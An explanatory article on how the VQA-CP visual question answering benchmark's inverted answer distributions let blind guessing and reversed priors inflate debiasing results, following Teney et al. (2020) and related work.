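# How VQA-CP's inverted answer distributions inflated debiasing results (Teney et al., 2020)

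## What is VQA-CP, and why are its training and test answers nearly opposite?

VQA-CP is a benchmark for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. Its makers split the data so that the common answers to each kind of question differ sharply between training and test, to catch models that guess from the question without using the image. Teney et al. (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the two answer distributions are roughly opposite, and that trivial methods exploiting this, including random guessing, beat the published methods on some or all question types.

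Teney et al. opened their paper with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The measure here was accuracy on VQA-CP's test questions, which was supposed to indicate whether a model had learned to use the image. By 2020 it had become the target of a line of debiasing methods, training methods meant to stop a model from relying on the usual answers.

### The task and its scoring rule

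Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set up the task in *VQA* and collected a large dataset for it. They took 204,721 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and asked crowd workers to write three questions about each one that would stump a "smart robot". Ten other workers then answered each question in a word or short phrase.

Because 89% of the answers are single words, researchers could treat the task as classification. They list the most common answers in the training data, often a thousand or more. In the original dataset, a list of 1,000 covered 82.67% of all the answers people had given. The model takes a question and an image, scores every answer on the list, and outputs the one with the highest score. It can do fairly well without using the image, by learning which answers tend to go with which opening words of a question.

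Papers report accuracy for three categories of question. Yes/no questions made up 38.37% of the original dataset and number questions 12.31%. The rest, about half, were "other" questions, which cover colours, objects, sports, rooms and everything else.

People disagree about pictures, so the scoring rule gives partial credit. If *n* of the annotators gave the same answer as the model, the model earns

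accuracy = min(*n*/3, 1).

An answer gets full marks if at least three annotators gave it. The official evaluation code, described in VQA's *Results Format Overview*, averages this score over every set of nine annotators out of the ten. As a result, an answer that four or more people gave earns 100%, while one that three people gave earns 90%, two people 60% and one person 30%.

The scoring rule gives credit for minority answers, and sometimes gives full marks to two opposite answers to the same question. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, found that for more than 13% of yes/no questions in the original dataset, more than three annotators said "yes" and more than three said "no", so either answer earned full marks. Answering "yes" to every yes/no question scored 71%, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them. Credit for minority answers is also why some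 methods that should score zero on VQA-CP do not.

### Answer priors

In the original VQA dataset, some answers can often be guessed without looking at the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was correct for 39% of those that began "How many". An answer prior is how often an answer occurs for a given question type, regardless of the image. A question type is one of 65 categories set by the first words of the question, such as "how many" or "what color is the".

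These priors come partly from how people wrote the questions. The workers could see the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a", without reading the rest, would score 87% on those questions. Other priors come from the world. Kafle and Kanan found 73 copies of the question "What color are the trees?", and the majority answer was green for 70 of them.

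A test set drawn at random from the same pool has the same priors as the training set, so a model that has memorised them still benefits at test time. The benefit was large in the tests by Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, where always giving the most common answer for the question type scored 37.54%. A neural network given only the question reached 50.39%, and a comparable network also given the image reached only 57.75%. People answering without the image scored 40.81% (on a different portion of the test data), so the question-only network had probably learned patterns specific to this dataset as well as some common sense.

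Goyal and colleagues tried to fix this by collecting more images. For each question, they showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked for one where the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten new people then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about twice as many image-question pairs. Most of its questions come with two similar images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image must get at least one of them wrong.

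The pairing weakened the priors considerably. The entropy of the answers within a question type, a measure of how evenly they spread, rose by 56% on average. But for 22% of the original questions the workers found no suitable second image, and for about 9% the new annotators gave the old answer. "Yes" and "no" became much closer to equally common, while for a question type such as "how many", some answers were still more common than others. A network that saw only the question scored 43.01% on the new data, down from 48.21% on the old. The test portion still had the same priors as the training portion, so models could still raise their scores by using whatever bias survived the balancing.

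### How the VQA-CP split works

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) created VQA-CP, or "VQA under Changing Priors", by redividing existing questions and images between the training and test sets without altering them. They presented the paper at a conference in 2018. They made version 1 from the original VQA dataset and version 2 from VQA v2; "VQA-CP" without a number means version 2.

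They merged the source dataset's training and validation sets, because its test answers are not public. Then they grouped examples that had both the same question type and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if the answer to both was "white". If the dog was black, the question went into a different group.

Next they assigned each whole group to either training or test. The procedure goes through the groups one at a time and puts each into the test set, unless it is already in the training set. After each step, it looks for words in the test groups' question types and answers that do not yet occur in training, and adds to training the unassigned group that covers the most of them. Once the test set holds about a third of the data, all the remaining groups go into training.

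The word check is meant to keep the test fair, since a model can't reasonably be expected to answer "skiing" if it never saw the word in training. In the finished split, 99.01% of the content words in test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers.

VQA-CP has about 438,000 training questions on 121,000 images and about 220,000 test questions on 98,000 images. The source portions contain only about 123,000 different images, so most images must appear in both the training and test sets, with different questions. This fits the aim of changing the answers but not the kind of image. The makers defined no validation split, the separate portion researchers normally use to tune a model's settings, and this omission later had consequences.

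### Why the priors come out nearly opposite

Nobody had to set out to invert the answers. The inversion follows from moving whole groups.

Suppose a question type has 1,000 questions, 600 with the answer "yes" and 400 with the answer "no". A random split would give roughly 60% "yes" in both training and test. VQA-CP instead groups the questions by answer and assigns each whole group to either training or test. If the "no" group goes to training and the "yes" group to test, every test question of this type has the answer "yes". (If both groups go to the same side, the type doesn't occur on the other side.) So when a yes/no question type appears on both sides, anyone who knows the majority answer in training can infer that the majority answer in test is the opposite.

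The rule still holds for questions with more than two possible answers, but it reveals less about the correct one. For "what sport" questions, "tennis" is the most common answer in training and "baseball" is the most common in the test. For "what color" questions, "white" and "black" are common in training, while "red" is the most common test answer. Ruling out "white" still leaves many other colours, so the flaw has the largest effect on yes/no questions.

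VQA-CP's procedure has no target proportions. It puts the whole "yellow" group for a question type in either training or the test, which also affects the answers to individual questions. *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021) reports that the most common answer to "What color is the banana?" is "yellow" in training and "green" in the test. Later descriptions tend to make the design sound more measured than it was. For example, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, illustrates it with bananas that are 80% yellow in training and 20% yellow in the test.

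The split fully separates only the one answer that counts as correct for grouping. Each question keeps the other annotators' answers, so an example in a "no" group may still have two or three votes for "yes", and those votes count in scoring. The training answers for such a question type are therefore mostly "no" with a small share of "yes", and the test answers are the reverse.

As a rule of thumb, Teney and colleagues write that within a question type, an answer's share of the test set is roughly proportional to one divided by its share of the training set. With only two answers, this rule swaps their shares exactly. If "no" has 90% of the training answers and "yes" has 10%, the reciprocals are about 1.1 and 10, which scale to 10% "no" and 90% "yes" in the test set. With more answers, the rule only shifts weight from common answers towards rare ones. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language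 Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, similarly call the two distributions "almost inverse".

Teney and colleagues also traced the problem to how examples are split between the training and test sets. The split is random in VQA v2, so knowing which set an example is in gives no information about its answer. VQA-CP instead splits examples by question type and answer, so anyone who knows a question's type and that it comes from the test set has evidence about the answer without seeing the image.

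### What the first tests found

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues ran existing models on both datasets, training each model from scratch on that dataset's training data. The models date from 2015 and 2016, and their scores are of historical interest only. Neural Module Networks (NMN) assemble a network from small specialised parts based on the question's structure. Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) use the question to determine which image regions get the most weight. Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) had won the 2016 VQA Challenge.

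| Method | VQA v2, all questions | VQA-CP, all questions | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 64.42% | 19.36% |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.01% | 15.95% | 67.95% | 35.09% |
| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% | 73.38% | 38.94% |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 68.89% | 38.35% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 77.91% | 41.01% |

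Every method fell by more than 23 points. The first row should be zero on VQA-CP, since the most common training answer for a question type is never the official answer to a test question of that type. Agrawal and colleagues attribute its actual score of 8.76% to disagreement among annotators. Disagreement could plausibly explain a score of that size, because most of it comes from yes/no questions, and Kafle and Kanan's count suggests that either answer is accepted for well over a tenth of those.

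The paper's own model, GVQA, uses separate parts to recognise what is in the picture and to work out what kind of answer fits the question. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP, about six points above SAN, the model it was built from. To check that this lead didn't depend on one particular split, the team made four more with different random seeds. GVQA beat SAN on all of them, by 7.14 points on average.

When they built VQA-CP, Agrawal and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a model that answers from the image to recognise a black dog as black, even if "white" was the usual answer in training. The training and test images are of the same kind, so such a model should cope with the change in answers. The researchers also suggested that future models might fall back on priors, such as the sky usually being blue, when the image leaves the answer uncertain.

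The score drops in the table are good evidence that the models of the time relied on priors. It is much less clear that a high score would be evidence that a model doesn't rely on them. Every model in the table scored below 50% on the yes/no questions, which is worse than chance. Such a model could improve its score by reversing every answer, without looking at the images.

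## How can guessing without looking at the image beat published methods?

Guessing can beat published methods on yes/no and number questions, because VQA-CP's training answers can be used to predict which answers will be common in the test set. Teney and colleagues showed this with four simple baselines that they considered useless in practice. Random guessing draws an answer in proportion to how common it was in training, and inverted random guessing favours the answers that were rare. Neither uses the image. Top-answer masking discards a trained network's top answer. The random-image regularizer penalises a network during training for giving the right answer when shown the wrong image.

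The network is UpDn (bottom-up top-down attention), a standard model that detects objects in the image and weights each one based on the question. Most debiasing methods at the time were additions to it.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All | All, held-out in-domain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 10.44% | 37.62% |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
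| UpDn | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |
| UpDn with regularizer, λ = 5 | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 51.15% | 59.28% |
| UpDn with regularizer, λ = 12 | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | 52.01% | not reported |

The first four columns of scores are for VQA-CP's test questions. The last column is for 8,000 examples that Teney and colleagues held out from the training data to test the same trained model with unchanged answer priors. Learned-Mixin+H, a debiasing method from 2019, had the best overall score of the nine published methods they compared.

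Inverted guessing beat all nine published methods on yes/no questions, where the best of them had 72.78%, and on number questions, where the best had 31.12%. It got almost nothing right in the "other" category, so overall it beat only GVQA, the model that VQA-CP's makers proposed with the dataset. The regularizer with λ = 12 beat all nine overall, but in the "other" category it was three points behind the best published method, which had 47.24%.

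### Guessing from a table of counts

Random guessing needs no neural network. In training, the program counts how often each answer occurs with each of 65 question types, identified by their opening words. At test time, it finds the type with the longest opening that matches the question and draws an answer at random from that type's counts. An answer with 30% of the counts has a 30% chance of being drawn.

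Inverted guessing replaces each answer's count with one divided by that count before drawing an answer. This would give very rare answers very large weights, so Teney and colleagues dropped every answer whose count was below a fixed threshold. That left "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 answers to other questions.

Suppose a yes/no question type has 900 "no" answers and 100 "yes" answers in training, and that the test has 90% "yes". Random guessing says "no" 90% of the time. It is right when it says "no" and the answer is "no", or says "yes" and the answer is "yes":

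0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

Inversion swaps the two shares, so the program now says "yes" 90% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

The guesses are still random and made without the image. All of the improvement comes from knowing that the test set reverses the proportions of the training answers. If the training answers were 60% "no" and the test answers 60% "yes", guessing in the training proportions would score 48% and guessing in the reversed proportions would score 52%. With an even split, reversing the proportions would make no difference.

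Inversion still works only if "yes" has at least a small count in the rows where "no" dominates, because the program can't draw an answer with a count of zero. Those small counts presumably come from annotators who disagreed with the majority in the training data.

Number questions work in much the same way, because only three numerals pass the threshold. If "2" and "3" are common training answers for a question type and "1" is rare, inversion puts most of the weight on "1". Other questions have 1,100 possible answers, so inversion spreads the weight over many rare answers that are nearly all wrong. Inverted guessing therefore did worse on these questions than plain guessing.

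On the held-out in-domain set, inversion lowered the yes/no score from 70.10% to 55.36%. The drop is smaller than in the invented example, probably because some yes/no question types have both their "yes" and "no" groups in training. Answers to those types are closer to balanced, so inversion changes little.

### Reversing a trained model's answers

Top-answer masking does not change UpDn's training. After UpDn scores the possible answers, the method sets the highest score to minus infinity, so the model outputs the answer with the second-highest score. For a yes/no question, the top two answers are nearly always "yes" and "no", so masking in effect gives the opposite answer.

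This raised UpDn's yes/no score from 42.98% to 82.44%. It also more than doubled the score on number questions, since the second choice was more often right than the first. It halved the score on other questions, where UpDn's first choice is often correct. The overall score rose by less than two points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

On the held-out set, where questions are like those in the training data, masking cut UpDn's overall accuracy from 64.73% to 30.90%. A method that made the model better at reading images should not halve its accuracy on such questions.

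### What a coin flip would score

Chance level on yes/no questions is above 50% because the VQA scoring rule gives credit for minority answers. On VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, Teney and colleagues' random guessing scored 65.55% on yes/no questions and inverted guessing 64.11%. A blind guesser would score 65% if it earned full marks on half of the questions and 30%, the credit for matching a single annotator, on the other half.

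Such disagreement is common. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) found in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* that all ten annotators gave the same answer to only 33% of questions in VQA v2's validation data.

The masking experiment provides an estimate of chance accuracy on VQA-CP's own test questions. If UpDn's first and second choices are "yes" and "no" in either order, guessing between them at random would score about 63% on average, midway between the first choice's 42.98% and the second choice's 82.44%. Ordinary UpDn therefore scored about 20 points below chance.

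Four of the nine published methods in the comparison scored between 47.72% and 59.74% on yes/no questions, which is also below this level. The best was about ten points above it. Teney and colleagues don't make this comparison; it is an inference from their scores. It suggests that a method could improve from 43% to 60% on yes/no questions by making the model's answers more random.

Teney and colleagues point out in a footnote that if random answers can beat a trained model, a model may score best before or early in training and get worse as it learns.

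### Penalising the right answer to the wrong image

The random-image regularizer is the baseline closest to published debiasing methods. Its stated purpose is to discourage a model from answering correctly when the image is unrelated to the question. A model that can correctly answer "What color is the dog?" when shown a photograph of a kitchen must be relying on something other than the dog.

Teney and colleagues first trained UpDn normally for 25 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then continued with two copies of every question. One copy kept its own image, and the other got an image taken at random from another question in the same small batch. For the matched copy, the model minimised the usual loss, binary cross-entropy, which rewards high scores for correct answers and low scores for the rest. For the mismatched copy, it minimised an auxiliary loss:

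L_aux = softmax(*s*)[*k*] = exp(*s*_k) / Σ_j exp(*s*_j).

Here *s* is the list of scores that the model gives to all the possible answers, and *k* is the correct answer to the original question. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the auxiliary loss is simply the probability of the correct answer. The full objective is

total loss = Σ L_BCE(question, own image) + λ Σ L_aux(question, random image),

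where λ sets how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training.

The flaw is in what the penalty rewards. A sensible model shown an irrelevant image should be unsure. But suppose the correct answers for a question type are 90% "no", and the model, having no useful image, says "no" with probability *p* and "yes" otherwise. Its average penalty is

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

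An unsure model, with *p* = 0.5, has an average penalty of 0.5. Always answering "yes" gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.1. The formula therefore favours confidence in the answer that was rare in training, which on VQA-CP is the common answer in the test set. The ordinary loss on matched images has the opposite effect, but a larger λ reduces its influence.

The penalty can also apply to correct answers. "No" is the right answer to "Is there a giraffe?" for most of the photographs that the procedure picks at random.

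In the same year, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020) published nearly the same loss as a debiasing method in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*. They also paired questions with random images from the same batch, and added α*P* to the ordinary loss, where *P* is the probability of the original answer and α is a weight. They started from a different idea, that a model should first judge whether an image is relevant to the question. This led to a penalty of −log(1 − *P*), but they found training more stable when they minimised *P* directly.

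Zhu and colleagues reported 57.59% overall on VQA-CP and presented their method as making models use the image. It may well do some of that, but the calculation above also applies to their loss, and an overall score on VQA-CP cannot distinguish better use of the image from reversed priors.

### Why overall accuracy picks the wrong setting

Teney and colleagues tried ten values of λ, from 0 to 12. The best overall test score came at λ = 12, so a larger value might have scored even higher. That score was 16.55 points above plain UpDn's, with gains of 40.91 points on yes/no questions, 29.42 on number questions and only 0.25 on other questions.

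The published scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% are number questions and 56% are other questions. Given those shares, yes/no questions account for about 12 points of the overall increase, number questions for about 4.5 and other questions for about 0.1.

Reversing the priors helps least on these questions, so they are the best place to look for real improvement. Accuracy on them was highest at λ = 5, at 45.99%. Raising λ from 5 to 12 lowered this accuracy by 1.79 points and held-out in-domain accuracy by five, but raised overall test accuracy by more than four. A researcher who chose λ by overall accuracy would therefore pick 12 over 5, even though it does worse on the harder questions and in-domain.

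Teney and colleagues also ran the sweep with models trained and tested on other questions alone:

| λ | VQA-CP test, other questions | Held-out in-domain set, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain UpDn) | 45.96% | 59.14% |
| 1 | 46.60% | 58.19% |
| 2 | 47.85% | 57.52% |
| 4 | 47.95% | 56.89% |
| 8 | 47.01% | 54.93% |
| 12 | 46.20% | 53.27% |

They saw a "sweet spot" where the test score improves and the in-domain score drops only slightly, and took this as a sign of better generalization. The evidence for that is fairly weak. At λ = 4, the model gained 1.99 points on the test and lost 2.25 in-domain, so the gain and loss were about equal. λ = 2 looks slightly better, with a gain of 1.89 and a loss of 1.62. Still, both gains are about two points, far smaller than the 16.55 that the overall score suggests.

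Methods can also be combined by question category. Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can identify a question's category from its text more than 99% of the time, so one could use inverted guessing for yes/no and number questions and ordinary UpDn for the rest. Given the category shares above, this combination should score about 56% overall. That would beat the regularizer and all nine published methods in the comparison, without any debiasing and without using the image for nearly half of the questions.

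### How far the comparison holds

The comparison left out at least one stronger method. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, had reported 58.95% overall in March 2020, with 84.37% on yes/no questions, 49.42% on number questions and 48.21% on other questions. All four scores are higher than those of inverted guessing and the regularizer, though the lead over guessing on number questions is only 0.12 points. Teney and colleagues cite the paper but don't include its scores. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) lists a best overall score of 66.49%, so the baselines' scores are no longer records. These higher scores don't weaken the demonstration much, because blind guessing that comes within about a point of the leading method on yes/no questions is nearly as strong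 evidence of a problem as blind guessing that beats it.

The learned baselines also benefited from selection on the test set. Teney and colleagues reported each model at the epoch where it scored highest on the test set, a practice they call "flawed", and they also chose the two values of λ in the main table by test score. The learned baselines' scores are therefore somewhat optimistic, and the regularizer's 55.37% is not an estimate of what it would score on an unseen test. Inverted guessing doesn't benefit from this selection because it has no epochs to choose from. The selection is fair in this experiment because the aim was to find out how high a score one can get by exploiting the benchmark.

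Small differences in the table are not very reliable. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* asked for a measure of statistical significance, but the published table has none, even though the paper recommends that others average small improvements over several runs. Scores can change a lot when a method is rerun. When Chen and colleagues ran Learned-Mixin+H themselves, they got almost the same overall score, 52.45%, but 44.46% on number questions instead of 31.12%.

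Noise of that size could easily reverse the order of the regularizer and inverted guessing on yes/no questions, where they are 0.64 points apart, but it could not plausibly explain the 40-point gap between UpDn and its own reversed answers. Teney and colleagues write that the regularizer approaches random guessing without surpassing it, but in their table it is slightly ahead on yes/no questions.

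## Did the published methods gain from the same flaw?

The published methods probably gained from the same flaw, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Most of the gains on VQA-CP came from yes/no and number questions, where reversing the answer priors works best. This is consistent with the methods exploiting the flaw but doesn't prove that they did, because a model that made better use of the image would also improve on yes/no questions.

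The methods date from 2018 to 2020 and their scores are now outdated, but the methods are still points of comparison. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) lists RUBi, HINT and Learned-Mixin+H among recent state-of-the-art debiasing methods.

### How three methods act on answer priors

A debiasing method can remove a prior or reverse it. Reversing the prior scores higher on VQA-CP's yes/no questions, although it only replaces one bias with another.

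Adversarial regularization is meant to remove the prior. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) add a second classifier, the adversary, which is trained to predict the answer from the question alone. The adversary and the main model share a question encoder, which turns the words into numbers. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its errors, but the sign of the adjustment (the gradient) is flipped before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes to make the adversary worse. If this works, the likely answer can no longer be predicted from the encoded question, and the main model has to use the image to find it.

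*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) also uses a question-only network, but to change how much the main model learns from each example. The network produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and RUBi multiplies the main model's scores by this mask before computing the loss. In the paper's example, the question is "What color is the banana?" and the mask favours "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If it is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns little from examples it could answer from the question alone and more from the exceptions. RUBi removes the question-only network after training.

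Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, start with a model that sees only the question type. They then train the main model in combination with it, so that the main model has no need to learn what the first one already knows. In Learned-Mixin, the combined prediction is

softmax(log *p* + *g* log *b*),

where *p* is the main model's probabilities, *b* is the question-type model's, and *g* is a weight of zero or more that the main model learns to set for each example. At test time, they use *p* alone.

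Whether this removes or reverses the prior depends on *g*. Suppose 90% of the training answers to a question type are "no" and the image doesn't help predict the answer. The best combined prediction has odds of 9 to 1 for "no". The question-type model contributes odds of 9^*g* to 1, so the main model must contribute 9^(1 − *g*) to 1. At *g* = 1, the main model's odds are even, so the prior is removed. At *g* = 2, they are 1 to 9, so the main model assigns 90% probability to "yes", which exactly reverses the prior.

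The combined prediction is the same in both cases, so the ordinary loss doesn't favour either. But Learned-Mixin+H also penalises the entropy of the question-type model's contribution, which favours a larger *g*. In Clark and colleagues' examples from VQA-CP's training data, the penalty raised *g* from 0.87 to 4.32 for "What color is the door?" and from 4.65 to 5.96 for "Is this a black bear?". The calculation above isn't theirs, and it simplifies their model, which scores each answer separately. Still, it suggests how the method could learn reversed priors without anyone intending it.

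### The three practices that Teney and colleagues criticised

Teney and colleagues audited 11 methods for three practices.

The first practice is relying on how the makers of VQA-CP split the data. Learned-Mixin clearly does this, since its question-type model uses the same 65 categories as the split. Teney and colleagues were most alarmed by a method that used the dataset's own question-type labels. They also include methods that only reduce how much answers depend on the question, which seems too broad. VQA-CP's makers built it to penalise reliance on question priors, so a method can reasonably target them. The more specific problem is that a method may exploit the reversal, which has no counterpart outside the benchmark. Teney and colleagues note that this can happen inadvertently through the second practice.

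That practice is model selection on the test set. VQA-CP has no validation split because, according to earlier researchers cited by Grand and Belinkov, it is hard to vary the priors of yes/no questions across more than two splits. Grand and Belinkov held out a random tenth of the training data to decide when to stop training, but still chose their final models on the test set. They explain that models that do best on in-domain data tend to have too little regularization for the test set.

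Choosing settings by their test scores always inflates results somewhat. It does more harm on VQA-CP, because the settings that suit its reversed priors may be very different from those that suit the training data. Keeping the best-scoring setting can therefore produce a model that reverses the training priors, even if nobody intended it.

Si and colleagues later measured the effect of model selection on their own benchmark, using Zhu and colleagues' method, which has nearly the same loss as the random-image regularizer. The method beat plain UpDn by 0.24 points when they selected models on the out-of-distribution test data, but lost by 1.18 points when they selected on in-domain validation data. Although both differences are small, whether the method appeared to work depended on the data used for selection.

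The third practice concerns in-domain accuracy. Researchers usually trained a model on VQA-CP for the out-of-distribution test, then trained a new copy on VQA v2 to check that the method did no harm on ordinary data. This tests two different models. The random-image regularizer at λ = 12 shows how much the second can hide:

| Test of in-domain accuracy | UpDn | With regularizer, λ = 12 | Change |
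|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, held-out set, all questions | 64.73% | 54.24% | −10.49 |
| Retrained on VQA v2, all questions | 59.93% | 57.24% | −2.69 |
| Same model, held-out set, yes/no | 79.45% | 64.22% | −15.23 |
| Retrained on VQA v2, yes/no | 77.66% | 76.53% | −1.13 |

Most of the difference comes from the yes/no rows. In VQA v2, "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so there is hardly any prior to reverse. A model that answers "no" with probability *p* when the image is useless has an average penalty of 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is, so the regularizer no longer pushes the model towards either answer.

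Retraining doesn't always hide the loss in accuracy. Grand and Belinkov's method lost about 11 points both on their held-out data and after retraining on VQA v2. Learned-Mixin+H scored 56.35% on VQA v2, against 63.26% for Learned-Mixin without the entropy penalty. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) attributes this drop to over-correction, especially on yes/no questions. The problem was visible in the results by question category, where Learned-Mixin+H scored 65.06% on yes/no questions, about the same as random guessing in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

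### Where the gains came from

The methods' published scores provide a simple check. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost on VQA-CP's test questions compared with a baseline model that didn't use it.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization, 2018 version | +23.22 | +3.55 | −10.57 | +1.43 |
| Adversarial regularization, Grand and Belinkov | +18.04 | +2.61 | −3.83 | +3.53 |
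| RUBi | +25.80 | +7.47 | −0.02 | +8.65 |
| Learned-Mixin | +29.80 | +2.43 | +1.63 | +9.96 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | +29.60 | +18.94 | +3.02 | +13.19 |

The Learned-Mixin rows use Teney and colleagues' UpDn run as the baseline, so the smaller differences in those rows are approximate. The other rows use the baseline that the methods' developers trained.

RUBi is the clearest case because it improved only on yes/no and number questions. Its accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on number questions, while accuracy on other questions went from 43.20% to 43.18%. Cadene and colleagues averaged five runs, and scores on other questions varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so the 0.02-point drop is not a detectable change. A model that had learned to use the image should have improved on those questions too.

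Cadene and colleagues also tried rebalancing the training samples by question type, which raised yes/no accuracy to 61.55%. Rebalancing therefore produced more than two-thirds of RUBi's gain on these questions without using its mask. The remaining seven points could come from better use of the image, reversed priors or both.

The same uncertainty applies to every large yes/no gain in the table. UpDn scores about 20 points below chance on these questions on the test set but 79.45% in-domain, so it can evidently get some information from the image that its priors override on the test. A method that reduced its reliance on those priors would produce a large, genuine gain. In-domain accuracy helps distinguish such a gain from one that exploits the flaw, though even a sound method should lose a little accuracy in-domain, where the priors are useful.

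Grand and Belinkov had reported much of this pattern a year before Teney and colleagues. They described VQA-CP's priors as "inverted" and found that adversarial regularization helped with yes/no questions but hurt on questions with many possible answers. The effect was largest on VQA-CP version 1, where yes/no accuracy rose from 42.58% to 77.64% and accuracy on other questions fell from 42.71% to 26.97%. In-domain accuracy fell from 65.79% to 46.94%. The overall test score was still a new record, 7.82 points above the baseline.

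Looking at individual answers, they found that the regularized models often ignored important words in the question and were swayed by whatever stood out in the image. This failure differs from reversing the priors, and it would explain the losses on other questions. They concluded that the technique needed more work before anyone could rely on it, so it is hard to count them among the researchers who mistook a high VQA-CP score for success.

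### Training models to look at the wrong part of the image

The best experimental evidence about particular methods concerns HINT and SCR, which train a model to base its answers on the image regions that matter and don't work on the answer priors directly. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) uses maps of where people looked when answering, and penalises the model if it ranks the regions differently. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) penalises the model if the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one, or if the most important region favours a wrong answer.

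Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether it matters which regions the model learns to use. They fine-tuned UpDn with each method using four sets of importance scores: the human-based scores, the same scores reversed so that irrelevant regions counted most, random scores, and random scores that changed on every pass through the data. They averaged each result over five runs.

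| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Plain UpDn scored 40.1%. All eight versions scored eight or nine points higher, whichever regions they used. Statistical tests on 5,000 subsets of the test set found no significant differences between versions of the same method, though every version differed significantly from UpDn. The versions also mostly got the same questions right and wrong. For example, the human-based version of HINT agreed with each of the other HINT versions on about 90% of the questions.

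Human guidance made the models somewhat better at using relevant image regions, but they were still unreliable. For 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making the model forget its training priors. In line with this, UpDn's accuracy on its training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. Its accuracy on VQA v2, where the priors still hold, fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with either method.

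They then tried to get the same gain with no guidance at all. They added a second loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the right one:

total loss = BCE(*P*, *A*) + λ BCE(*P*, **0**).

BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss, *P* the model's scores, *A* the correct answers and **0** a list of zeros. With λ = 1, the model scored 48.9% when the second loss covered only a fixed 1% of the training data. Applying that loss to all of the data gave 48.2%.

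The reason this helps isn't obvious. If a model minimised the combined loss exactly on all of the data, each score would be half of what it would otherwise be, which would leave the order of the answers and the accuracy unchanged. The gain must therefore come from how training proceeds or when it stops. The result weakens the case for HINT and SCR, since a disturbance with no information about images or priors did about as well as they did.

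Teney and colleagues suggest that HINT and SCR may also have gained from information leaked about the test set. The human annotations cover only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions happen to be distributed more like the test answers, so fine-tuning on them could cause such a leak. They knew of no measurement of this effect. It can't be the only explanation for gains of this size, because the zeroing loss doesn't need the annotations.

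The experiment shows that HINT's and SCR's gains on VQA-CP did not depend on attending to the relevant image regions. It doesn't show that the models reversed their priors, since a model that had only lost them would also improve. The experiment is also not fully independent of the later critique by Teney and colleagues, which Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan co-authored.

### The case for the methods

Clark and colleagues present their method as one for biases that are already known. The title of their paper refers to "known dataset biases", and they explain that they choose features whose link to the answer they know will disappear or reverse in the test. Someone who knows that a dataset has a particular bias might well want such a method, but its VQA-CP score doesn't show how well it would work on a bias nobody has noticed.

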